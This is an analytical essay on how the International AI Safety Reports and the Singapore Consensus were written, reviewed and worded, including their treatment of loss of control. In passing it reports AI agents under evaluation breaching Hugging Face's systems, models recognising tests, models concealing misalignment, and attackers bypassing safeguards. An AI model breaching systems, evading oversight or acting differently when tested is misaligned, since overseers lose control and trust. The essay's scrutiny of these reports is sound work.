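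Whether a point was recorded as a differing view could depend on where a member chose to raise it. In an endorsement published in a press release, the Australian nominee, Bronwyn Fox, praised the report but hoped that Australia would give First Nations peoples a stronger voice in later editions. Seoighe's second note was also a request for the next edition, but it appears in the report under "Differing views".

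Absorption probably explains more of the silence than reluctance does, because members have described it happening. The difference can't be estimated without the panel's comments. If the secretariat published them, even without names, readers could count the objections that the writers accepted, the ones the chair overruled and the ones members withdrew.

### "Some experts" without names

The writers had a duty to show where and why the wider field disagrees. They did this mostly in the main text of the interim report, attributing the differing views to "some experts" or "other researchers".

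The interim report's section on loss of control covers scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system, even one that is clearly causing harm. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, some find them likely, and others consider them improbable but so severe that they deserve attention. According to the report, this dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed method for estimating the likelihood. The report also states that experts broadly agree that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind.

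The passage shows that the question is open and that the dispute concerns future systems, but not how many experts hold each opinion. "Some" would be accurate whether the field were evenly divided or nineteen out of twenty experts were on one side. The three opinions also overlap. If two people both put the chance at one in a thousand, one may call it implausible and the other may call it a low-probability risk that deserves attention. The passage presents them as two camps, though they disagree about what to do rather than about the probability.

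The interim report could have given numbers showing how widely estimates of the risks varied among the thousands of AI authors surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues. The same section cites that survey, but only to support the statement that some researchers now expect highly capable AI agents sooner than before.

The discussion of future progress explains its disagreement better, because a policymaker can learn from it what the two sides dispute and which future results would support each. By 2024, developers had improved their models mainly by "scaling", or training them with more computing power and more data. Some researchers thought this had brought real advances in understanding and reasoning, and that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could lead to systems that match people at most cognitive tasks. Sceptics replied that the models lacked causal reasoning,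 common sense and the ability to generalise from little data, and that more scaling alone would not supply them. If the sceptics were right, further progress would need conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and might take many years.

Some of the missing names are in the reference list. The interim report cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) for the view that scaling could lead to human-level systems. That paper's authors include Bengio, who chaired the interim report, Sören Mindermann, who was its scientific lead, and four of its senior advisers. The section on loss of control cites the paper again, as the work of "some leading researchers". Citing it was reasonable, since it is a prominent statement of the position. But "some AI researchers" suggests a group outside the report, and here it included the chair, who had the final say on the sentence.

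The sceptics on scaling include the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, Yann LeCun and Judea Pearl. On loss of control, the interim report cites a 2021 paper by Mitchell and a 2018 paper by the psychologist Gary Marcus to support the claim that little progress had been made towards dangerous kinds of AI. Both papers predate GPT-4, one of the models the report treats as state of the art. A reader who doesn't check the dates could assume that Mitchell and Marcus had examined the latest systems and remained unimpressed. Naming the researchers and dating their views in the text would have prevented that, but it might also have encouraged readers to judge the arguments by the fame of the people making them.

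The executive summary includes these disputes but has no references, so readers cannot tell from it who "some experts" are. It does explain, in general terms, that people disagree about the risks because they have different expectations of society's efforts to limit them and of how fast the technology will advance. The rules call for this kind of explanation, but not for saying who disagrees or how many do.

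### What the interim report left out

In a note after the conclusion, Bengio wrote that the short time available had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, and had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the next edition to treat two of them in more detail, the environmental impact of AI and the "AI divide", meaning countries' unequal access to the technology and its benefits. He also wanted it to draw on more of the literature and, in some cases, to be more explicit about how convincing studies were, given their methods.

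The deadline also narrowed the subject. The interim report focused on general-purpose AI, where progress was fastest and researchers understood the risks least. It set aside systems built for a single task, while acknowledging that they can also do serious harm, for example through biased hiring decisions or car crashes. Bengio's note makes clear that the deadline was the reason for many of the report's gaps. Without the note, readers could easily have concluded that 75 experts had judged the missing subjects less important.

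Bengio excluded companies for a different reason. He wrote that the team had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". The UK government's rules require only that a report be open about its contributors' interests, so the team went further than it had to. Only the writers, the senior advisers, specialists on particular sections and a very small number of civil society organisations had given input to the text.

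The exclusion was incomplete. Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, to the panel, which commented on the full draft. Pascale Fung advised the team before taking up a post at Meta. The report also cited a good deal of research by AI companies, marked with an asterisk in the reference list, but the developers of the leading models could not comment on the draft.

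This protected the first edition, which still had to earn trust, from the suspicion that OpenAI or Google had toned down a passage about its own products. The drawback was that only company staff could have corrected mistakes about unpublished test results or training methods. According to the report, developers often give independent auditors too little access to their models and data. Some staff might also have defended the view that scaling would continue to work. The report noted that several leading companies were betting on this.

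Bengio acknowledged the problem in his note, writing that companies had driven most of the recent advances and that their researchers also contributed to work on assessing and reducing risk. He invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the full report, and the team also let them comment on drafts of later editions.

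## The 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports: who reviewed what

The secretariat thanked five British organisations for their comments on the interim report. The full edition of January 2025 lists 33 outside organisations as reviewers, and the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 48, along with 71 individuals. The lists name the reviewers but don't include their comments, so an outsider can't tell from them what effect the reviews had.

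### From first draft to final text

The 2026 edition had 33 writers. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, headed a team of three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other writers. Thirteen of the 33 had also written for the 2025 edition. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the 2025 edition, advised Bengio while the team planned the 2026 edition from February to July 2025, and then stayed on as consultants.

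Outside specialists read the early drafts, and the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations read a consolidated draft. The UK government's account of the 2025 edition is shorter. It says that the secretariat organised the review, and that the chair and the writers considered all feedback and "included it where needed".

The secretariat's staff come from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, they handle the panel's comments and advise the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. This gives them some influence on the wording, though they have no formal say in it.

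| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | Final decision on scope, writers and wording |
| Writers, including leads | 30 | 33 | Draft the text and decide which comments to accept |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 | Advise and comment |
| Nominated panel | 33 | 32 | Comment; the 2024 rules add a right to record a differing view |
| Civil society organisations | 19 | 30 | Comment |
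| Companies | 14 | 18 | Comment |
| Individuals thanked for comments | 6 | 71 | Comment |
| Secretariat staff | 10 | 14 | Collect comments and coordinate edits |

Neither edition includes any group's comments or the writers' replies to them, which the climate panel publishes for its own reports.

For 2025, the chair, writers, senior advisers and panel total 96, the number of contributing experts that Bengio and colleagues give. For 2026, the same groups total 90, or 92 with the two planning advisers, so the "over 100" experts of the second edition must include some people who only commented.

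Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the 14 companies that reviewed the 2025 edition. OpenAI was not, but it is on the 2026 list. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the 2025 list, is not on the 2026 list, and no other Chinese company replaced it. The 2026 edition discusses Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, but their developers had less opportunity than their American competitors to correct mistakes. China's nominee and two senior advisers from Tsinghua University could still comment, but they might not know a company's unpublished results.

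SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Carnegie Endowment all reviewed the 2026 draft and also employed people who had written it. The field is small, and a colleague can be a harsh critic, but the safety report lacks a rule like the climate panel's, which separates review editors from writers. The list of 71 individuals doesn't give their employers, so a reader has to know already that James Manyika, for instance, is a senior executive at Google.

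Fourteen companies and more than a dozen officials reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition. The UK government stated that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the edition's content. That is accurate if "influence" means a veto, but in the ordinary sense of the word, people review a draft in order to influence it.

### "Technical feedback only"

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the Expert Advisory Panel only as an international panel that governments and international organisations had nominated. That October, in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy or regulatory approach. The 2026 edition repeats both statements.

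On this description, a panel member can point out that the writers have misread a study, but being listed does not mean the member agrees with the text. Officials can therefore take part without committing their ministries. The description also fits the statement that the writing team, under Bengio's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The 2024 rules give the final decision to the chair rather than the team, a difference that matters only if the two disagree.

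Other descriptions give the panel a larger role. The introduction to the 2026 edition includes it in a "writing team" of over 100 experts, although the account of the process a few pages earlier puts that team at just over 30 members. In a press release on publication day, the International AI Safety Report (2026) described the new edition as "backed by" the panel. An official who saw only the press release would reasonably conclude that the nominees of 29 governments had approved the findings, but the contributor page shows only that they had a chance to correct them.

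The 2026 edition opens with forewords by Bengio, the British minister Kanishka Narayan and the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose government hosted that year's summit. In his foreword, Vaishnaw called for fair access to computing power and data, the kind of policy demand the report's writers are not allowed to make. He also listed concentration of power among the subjects the edition reviews. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 table of contents has none.

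### The United States drops off the list

The panel changed little after the first full edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues in January 2025. The July membership list still has 33 seats, and the same people held 27 of them. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the OECD had sent new members, while Australia and the Philippines had yet to name theirs. The new American member was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, so the Trump administration, which had taken office in January, was still participating.

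The report's shorter updates in October and November 2025 described a panel from 30 countries. The 2026 edition lists 29, without the United States, and Bengio and colleagues give the same number on the chair's website. The usual description, "over 30 countries and international organisations", remained true because 29 countries and three organisations make 32. The edition's list of changes since 2025 does not mention the United States' departure.

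Bengio told a reporter in February 2026 that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and the American government has given no public reason. The timing suggests that the refusal was part of a general withdrawal from international bodies, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. But it had commented on drafts, so it may instead have objected to something in the text.

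Readers cannot tell whether the refusal changed the text, because the writers could have accepted American comments before the government withdrew its name. The edition still drew on American expertise. Its writers include researchers at MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley, and the largest American developers reviewed it.

The published rules do not include a step where members sign anything. By declining to sign, the United States showed that it, at least, regarded being listed as a form of support, whatever the contributor page says about technical feedback. It also disagreed in a way the rules do not provide for. Readers can infer from the missing name only that there may have been an objection, which a differing-views note would have explained.

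### Old rules and no differing views

The 2024 rules, written for the first report by Bengio and colleagues, call for a review and an update before any further reports. The UK government last changed its page for the rules in July 2025, when the second report was already in preparation. The page's log records only the original publication and a new list of panel members, so the government had not published a revision by then. The rules were already out of date on a small point, since they make no provision for a panel member from the OECD.

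The same page still describes the option of recording dissent, so panel members probably had it in 2026. However, no published rule guaranteed it. The 2026 edition's account of its process covers who reviews the draft but not what happens when a panel member disagrees.

The interim report has a "Differing views" page with two notes from Ireland. Neither full edition has such a page, and in both the reference material follows the conclusion. The rules also permit dissent in a footnote, but the footnotes in the opening pages of both editions cover definitions, scope and late news.

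The most likely reason the January 2025 report records no objections is that the writers had already dealt with them, as they had with Ireland's. The contributor list shows Susan Leavy, the Irish researcher who joined the project in that period, as a senior adviser, not a writer. The general disclaimer that the report does not represent any individual contributor's views can't explain the lack of recorded objections, because the interim report carried the same disclaimer and Ciarán Seoighe still wrote two notes.

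Absorption explains less about why the 2026 edition carried no note. Its scope was narrower, although Seoighe had asked in 2024 for a broader one, and Ireland still had a seat on the panel. Members may have accepted Bengio's argument that the new UN panel would cover the wider subjects. The phrase "technical feedback only" may also have discouraged them, since neither Irish note had corrected a technical error. The one government known to have been dissatisfied withdrew its name.

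The 2024 and 2025 reports said their writers disagreed on "several questions, minor and major." The 2026 introduction puts this more mildly, saying they disagreed on "some points." Their opinions may have moved closer together, or the narrower scope may have left less to argue about.

### Key Updates

Panel members and outside reviewers could not comment on developments that came after they read the draft. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than any earlier model on several difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Before the report came out at the end of January, Bengio added a "Chair's note" to the front, saying that o3 had passed a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently", and that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.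 He wrote that readers should bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team assessed the risks.

Bengio, the chair, therefore added the report's newest judgement alone after the writing had ended, and it concerned one of the most disputed questions in the report. The report does not record whether the panel saw the note. Bengio's solution was reasonable, because the alternatives were to publish an assessment known to be out of date or to delay it past the Paris summit. The note is also clearly separate from the text the reviewers had read.

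The Key Updates of autumn 2025 made such additions a regular part of the series. The first, published in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. In its foreword, Bengio wrote that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes occurring within weeks. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. It found that skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

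Far fewer people worked on the two updates. Including the leads, 18 people wrote the first and 13 wrote the second. Both list the same 23 senior advisers, and the panel again gave technical feedback. But the acknowledgements list only five outside experts who commented on the first update and three who commented on the second, and no companies or civil society organisations.

The Australian government's list of contributors to the second update doesn't match the update's own acknowledgements. Its webpage *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations from industry and civil society, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy. The government's page on the full 2026 edition lists the same four. Either the government copied the list from one page to the other, or the update's acknowledgements leave out some reviewers.

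A short text on one subject needs fewer specialists, so the quick review probably did little harm to technical accuracy. It was less suited to catching problems of emphasis and omission. Civil society groups are the reviewers most likely to ask why a subject is missing, and the updates were written in a few months without them. The full edition reused much of the updates' material a few months later, so that material was reviewed again. All eight outside experts thanked in the updates are also among the 71 individuals listed in the 2026 edition.

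Frequent publication also makes it harder to compare one text with the next. In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could complete some coding tasks that take people over two hours, with a 50% success rate. In February, they wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The second figure is lower because it is based on a higher standard of reliability, but a reader who compared only the times might think that AI had become worse at programming.

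The confidence of a statement can change just as quickly. The October highlights attributed the finding that models recognise tests to "a small number of studies", mostly in laboratories, and stressed that its practical meaning was uncertain. The February executive summary stated that it had "become more common" for models to tell a test from real use, and did not mention laboratories. New research may have justified the firmer wording, and published review comments would show whether anyone had questioned it.

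### Loss of control in three editions

The executive summaries of all three editions contain a short passage on loss of control. The passage is worth comparing across editions because Bengio's position on loss of control is well known and most officials will read nothing longer on the subject.

| Edition | The scenarios | Present systems | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Potential future scenarios" in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI, even once the harm is clear | "Broad consensus" that they lack the necessary capabilities | Experts disagree about how plausible the scenarios are and when they might occur |
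| January 2025 | "Hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | "Broad consensus" that they lack the necessary capabilities | Opinion "varies greatly", from implausible to likely |
| February 2026 | "Scenarios" with the same definition as in 2025 | They lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | No account of expert opinion |

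The definition of loss of control changed once, between 2024 and 2025. The definition in the interim report by Bengio required that society be unable to constrain a system even after the harm was clear. Since 2025 the definition has not mentioned harm, so it would include a system that escaped but caused no harm. It now requires that there be no clear way to regain control, which excludes a system that people lose control of for a few hours and then shut down.

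The 2025 report added the word "hypothetical", which makes the scenarios sound remote. It also moved the three expert opinions from the body into the same passage of the summary. Both changes could have pleased sceptics. The 2026 report removed "hypothetical" and "future", and replaced the three opinions in the summary with the observation about models that recognise tests.

The 2026 passage also omits the words "broad consensus". It simply states that current systems lack the capabilities, which sounds more certain but no longer indicates that the claim rests on expert agreement. An official who read only this summary would learn more about the evidence than in 2025 but less about the dispute. The loss is smaller than it looks, because the three opinions never came with numbers.

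Forecasts of AI progress went through a similar change. The 2024 summary reported that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The January 2025 report stated that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The 2026 summary keeps a range about as wide but no longer attributes the different positions to experts. It states instead that a shortage of data or energy could cause a plateau, and that AI that speeds up AI research could cause a dramatic acceleration.

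A divided team can easily agree on a statement about what is plausible. The 2026 writing group included Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could greatly accelerate its own development, and Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Both could accept that a slowdown and an acceleration are possible without agreeing on how likely each is.

Because the chair has final say over the text, it might drift towards Bengio's opinions. The removal of the word "hypothetical" could reflect either such drift or the evidence that had accumulated since 2024. The passage is still much more restrained than Bengio's own statements. In July 2026, speaking as co-chair of the UN panel, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).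 Either the writers and reviewers have moderated the text, or Bengio keeps the two roles separate.

An incident that summer tested the 2026 passage. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident in September, which it described in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said there that the three conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

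The UN panel's brief says people have lost control of an autonomous system once they can no longer "reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This definition is easier to meet than the safety report's. The incident might count under the brief's definition, but it would not under the safety report's February 2026 wording, because people stopped it and so had a way to regain control. Part of the difference between the two documents therefore comes from the definition, and only the rest from new evidence. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

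### Criticism and the next edition

In July 2024, before the first full edition came out, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) and a group at the Oxford Martin School brought experts together to discuss how the world could reach scientific agreement on the risks of AI. They concluded that no single institution or process could achieve this. Including more people wins political support but makes the work slower and its purpose less clear. A report that covers every subject can become incoherent. Peer-reviewed research is more rigorous, but AI companies hold the most recent information and often do not publish it.

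Bengio's team did not publish a point-by-point reply, but several later changes address these problems. The Key Updates made the series faster, and the narrower scope of the 2026 edition made it more coherent. Company reviewers could point out where published research was behind their own, although they had no duty to share what they knew. Each improvement had the drawback that the experts had described. The Key Updates list fewer reviewers, and the 2026 edition leaves several established harms to others. Two organisers of the criticism also became participants. The Carnegie Endowment reviewed both full editions, and Claire Dennis, who together with Hadrien Pouget wrote up the discussion, is listed in the 2025 secretariat.

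Pouget and Dennis also made recommendations for the UN panel, summarised in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). They wanted the panel to involve policymakers, as the climate panel does, and to cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks so that it would interest as many countries as possible. The safety report does neither. Not involving policymakers protects it from the kind of deletions that governments forced in Berlin in 2014, but it also means that governments have no stake in its wording and can leave, as the United States did, without disowning anything they had approved.

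Another proposal, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), would give the job to researchers. It argues that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, should organise the work, modelled on the climate panel. It also repeats a criticism of that model, that seeking consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes, because people can agree on them, and neglects unlikely but severe ones. The 2026 safety report partly avoids this problem by presenting four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, instead of one central forecast, but this gives officials less help in deciding which future to prepare for.

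The plans for later editions are vague. In early 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and it named Bengio as chair only for that year. He also chaired the 2026 edition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that many researchers want the safety report to continue. Some at the Oxford Martin School have suggested that the AI safety institutes of several countries produce it together, once or twice a year. The series would then depend less on one government, but the institutes would need a rule for appointing a chair. The 2024 rules don't include one because the UK had already chosen Bengio when it published them.

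## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026: agreement among conference participants

The Singapore Consensus sets out what its organisers believe has broad support among the people attending a conference in Singapore. Unlike the safety report, which depends on one chair's judgement, it has no such chair, and governments do not nominate a panel for it.

### The 2025 edition

Tegmark and colleagues built the first edition from existing lists, starting with the International AI Safety Report and adding thirteen other documents that propose research priorities or classify AI risks. Five of the thirteen came from AI companies and government bodies, and the other eight came from groups of researchers. With so many sources, the organisers were unlikely to miss a well-known topic, but they could more easily overlook one that was not yet on any list. The sources were also not fully independent of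 the organisers, since Bengio, who sat on the planning committee, had led one of the papers, and Stephen Casper, one of the five writing coordinators, had co-authored another.

Five of the eight committee members who wrote the consultation draft worked at universities and institutes in North America, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Singapore. The conference lasted one day, 26 April 2025. Eight hours of discussion split equally among the 100 or more participants would have given each person less than five minutes, so written comments probably did more than the discussion to settle points of detail. The writers revised the text over several rounds and published it on 8 May.

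Tegmark and colleagues describe the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Their account of the process doesn't specify how many participants had to agree or who decided when they disagreed, and it doesn't mention a final round in which participants could accept or reject the finished text.

### The 2026 edition

All eight members of the first edition's planning committee joined the second edition's steering committee, which had fourteen members. The newcomers included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. Lee Wan Sie also joined, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that organised the meeting. An industry body thus has a seat on the steering committee, whereas companies can only comment on the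 safety report.

Drafting seems to have moved from the steering committee to the writers. In 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, the steering committee and the conference participants received the text for comment. Before that, the seven writing coordinators, three of whom were lead writers, had presumably revised the 2025 edition. Five of the seven worked for IMDA or for two non-profit organisations, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, each of which also had someone on the steering committee.

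Starting from a published text saves time, but participants may hesitate to reopen what an earlier meeting settled. However, most of those who commented in 2026 were new. The 2026 edition lists 94 contributors besides the committee, writers and secretariat, and only about a fifth of them had also contributed in 2025.

Participants met on 18 and 19 May, though IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the dates as 17 to 19 May. The agency wanted the new edition to take account of the spread of AI agents and the growing number of scams, cyberattacks and sexual images made with AI.

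| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Eight members | Fourteen, including the same eight |
| Starting point | The safety report and thirteen named documents | The 2025 edition, the safety report and other research agendas, which the account of the process does not name |
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
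| Publication | 8 May | July |
| Areas of research | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |
| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents |

### Technical research without policy

Both editions cover technical research, such as methods for testing, building and monitoring AI systems, and leave out research on AI policy. Someone who wants governments to license powerful models and someone who opposes any new law can both support better tests for dangerous capabilities. Leaving out policy research also makes it easier for company staff, academics from rival countries and government officials to contribute to the same document. But a funder can't learn from either edition whether a grant would do more good if spent on technical research or on a study of how licensing, liability or inspections work.

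By 2026 this restriction had become awkward. Casper and Mindermann write in their conclusion that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives had not been enough to prevent them. They doubt that scientific progress is "even the main bottleneck" to managing the risks. If they are right, research on incentives and enforcement should be near the top of the list, but the scope excludes much of it.

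Some policy content is included despite the restriction. The chapter on societal resilience calls for research into which tools governments and companies can use to reduce risks, and into institutions for AI agents, such as reputation systems and new market rules. Most people would call that policy research. Casper and Mindermann also ask policymakers to set up better reporting by AI developers, and reject the idea of AI as a race between global powers. In practice, the restriction mainly excludes positions on particular laws, which participants were most likely to disagree about.

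### Definitions for one document

The glossary in each edition defines terms only for that document, so people can work on a shared text without first agreeing on a theory. For example, alignment is commonly defined as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Casper and Mindermann point out that scientists largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Much current research therefore defines alignment more narrowly as making AI behave as intended.

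Researchers can agree on that definition and still disagree about what would count as success. Good behavior in tests may reassure someone who thinks talk of goals is confused, but it won't reassure someone who suspects that the model has hidden goals. The 2026 edition does call for tests that can detect a model concealing its misalignment. But "alignment research" on a list of agreed priorities could refer to either person's project, and a funder would have to ask which. The glossaries define neither "consensus" nor "broad consensus".

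### Areas of mutual interest

AI companies and countries compete, so the organisers looked for work that competitors could share. Their model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues defined an "area of mutual interest" as research or information that developers would find it "in their self-interest to share widely". Casper and Mindermann require only that developers face "minimal downside risks" in working together on an area. The newer test is easier to pass, because a company may lose nothing by sharing something and still have no reason to share it.

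Filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data are a convincing example, because they are easy to share and no developer gains from training on such material. The 2026 edition also includes risk thresholds, shared incident reporting, standards for AI agents, and hardware that could let outsiders verify what a computer is running without exposing company secrets.

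It is less obvious that everyone benefits from managing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Casper and Mindermann count this as a mutual interest because such models spread across borders and no single developer can control them once they are released. Everyone shares the danger, but if researchers found that some models were too dangerous to release openly, the companies that rely on open releases would lose the most. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that keeping a model closed can also do harm, by hindering open science or concentrating power.

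Looking for mutual interests is a good way to find projects that can start soon. It helps little when safety measures burden one competitor more than another, for example when a company delays a release and its rival does not.

At an online leaders' meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, later proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The Consensus may not have prompted the proposal, since researchers had already been designing such systems, but the trial would be the kind of cooperation that Casper and Mindermann hoped to encourage.

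### Contributors without signatures

Both editions state that contributors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. The organisers could therefore include people whose employers might never have signed a joint text. The 2026 contributor list includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. No Chinese company reviewed Bengio's 2026 safety report, so the Singapore process reached developers that his had missed. Officials from the European Union, India, Britain, Japan and South Korea also contributed. Neither edition lists anyone from an American federal agency, but many Americans took part without needing their government's approval.

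The drawback is that nobody has to act on the Singapore Consensus. An employee's comments on a draft do not commit Huawei or OpenAI to funding a topic. As with the safety report's panel, being listed does not mean that a person accepts the whole text.

News reports can blur these distinctions. Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" had attended, although Tegmark and colleagues mention only participants from 11 countries. The title refers to backlash at the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration. Tegmark told Davies that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

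The Paris organisers had asked governments to endorse a political text, whereas the Singapore organisers asked individuals which research was worthwhile. Success in Singapore suggests that experts can discuss technical research productively while their governments disagree, but it doesn't show that the governments would have agreed on a better declaration.

### Priorities without a ranking

The organisers of the 2025 conference wanted to identify research areas and prioritise them, according to the website that presents the text by Tegmark and colleagues. They made more progress on identifying areas than on prioritising them. The 2025 edition sorts topics into three areas according to whether the work serves to assess a system's risks, build it safely or control it afterwards. Grouping topics by purpose leaves room for very different concerns. The 2026 edition covers both sexual images of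 children and AI systems that might one day escape human control, and nobody had to decide which was worse, although a ministry with money for only five projects would have to choose between such concerns.

Casper and Mindermann took a step towards ranking in 2026. Their executive summary calls three priorities critical in view of the past year's developments:

- preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, and limiting the damage it does
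- making open-weight models safer, now that they trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months
- testing and controlling systems that can recognise a test or undermine human oversight

They explain why each of these matters. On cyberattacks, for instance, they report that new AI capabilities raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. But they do not explain why these three matter more than the rest. The chapter on risk assessment opens with four worrying developments. The critical priorities cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual images, but not the fourth, psychological harm, which includes suicides in which chatbots were involved.

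People have already died in such cases, whereas Casper and Mindermann think a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". Such an attack might kill far more people, so they could reasonably have put the biological risk first, but they do not make that argument.

Mental health does appear in a separate note for policymakers, which lists the research "experts judge most urgent" in seven policy areas, with references to the main report. The note refers to 16 of the main report's 21 subsections, so the label "most urgent" excludes very little. The other five include mathematical guarantees of safety and the study of how models work internally. The experts may have considered these less urgent, but the note doesn't identify the experts or explain how they judged urgency.

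One urgent item is using non-agentic AI, which does not act on its own, to check and block the actions of AI agents. The main report's example is "Scientist AI", a proposal from a team led by Bengio. The idea may well deserve its place, but Bengio also sits on the steering committee, and the account of the process mentions no rule for members whose own research is under discussion.

### A fourth area and a missing heading

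Societal resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. In 2025 it was the last subsection of the chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann gave it its own chapter because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem into this chapter and added a subsection on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

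The reason for this change is clear, although the edition doesn't record who proposed it or whether anyone objected.

In a smaller, unexplained change, the 2026 table of contents no longer lists a subsection on metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable. Tegmark and colleagues had described it in the 2025 edition as an important open area of research. The 2026 chapter on risk assessment still discusses the quality and reproducibility of tests, though. The material may have been merged into other sections, or metrology may have been considered less important than before, which a ranked list would have shown.

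### Where the 2026 text records disagreement

The 2026 edition contains no vote, no threshold for "broad consensus" and no note on differing views. Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize the research objectives". They do not say how many disagreed or which priorities were in dispute. A funder would most want to understand this disagreement, since the document's purpose is to set priorities.

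Doubts about particular methods are easier to find. Most subsections open with short notes on recent developments, advantages and challenges. According to the notes on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, the method's unique practical value is unclear. The notes on scalable oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones, include a warning that developers could use the same techniques to build AI that people can no longer monitor reliably.

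If a few participants thought interpretability was a waste of money, their objection might have removed it from the summary in a process like the climate panel's. In Singapore, the topic could stay on the list with their objection beside it. Readers would then learn what the objection was, but not how many people shared it.

Casper and Mindermann are less careful when they describe opinion across the field. They report "a broad expectation in the scientific community" that models with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview will spread, disrupting cybersecurity within months. They cite no survey, so readers can't tell whether most researchers expected this or only most of those consulted in Singapore.

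### Agreement in practice: the companion report

The companion report on AI agents instead identifies recommendations that recur across research and technical documents from AI developers, and standards, laws and official guidance from several countries. It treats a principle as showing signs of convergence when several sources independently adopted or recommended it. The committee, conference participants and other experts then reviewed the text over several rounds.

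The ten principles cover the design, testing and operation of agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. An agent that books flights, for example, should not be able to delete files. Two Singaporean agencies recommend this principle, and China's industry ministry advises organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. OpenAI and Google have published versions of it, and Alibaba wrote a technical framework for it with the American companies Cisco and Okta. Casper and Mindermann consider it one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus.

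This kind of evidence has an advantage over comments at a conference, because a company that has built a control into its product has done more than agree that it sounds sensible, and the reader can look up the documents. But the sources may be less independent than they appear, because companies and agencies read one another's guidance. The Singaporean agency that organised the conference also wrote one of the frameworks that the companion report cites as evidence of convergence.

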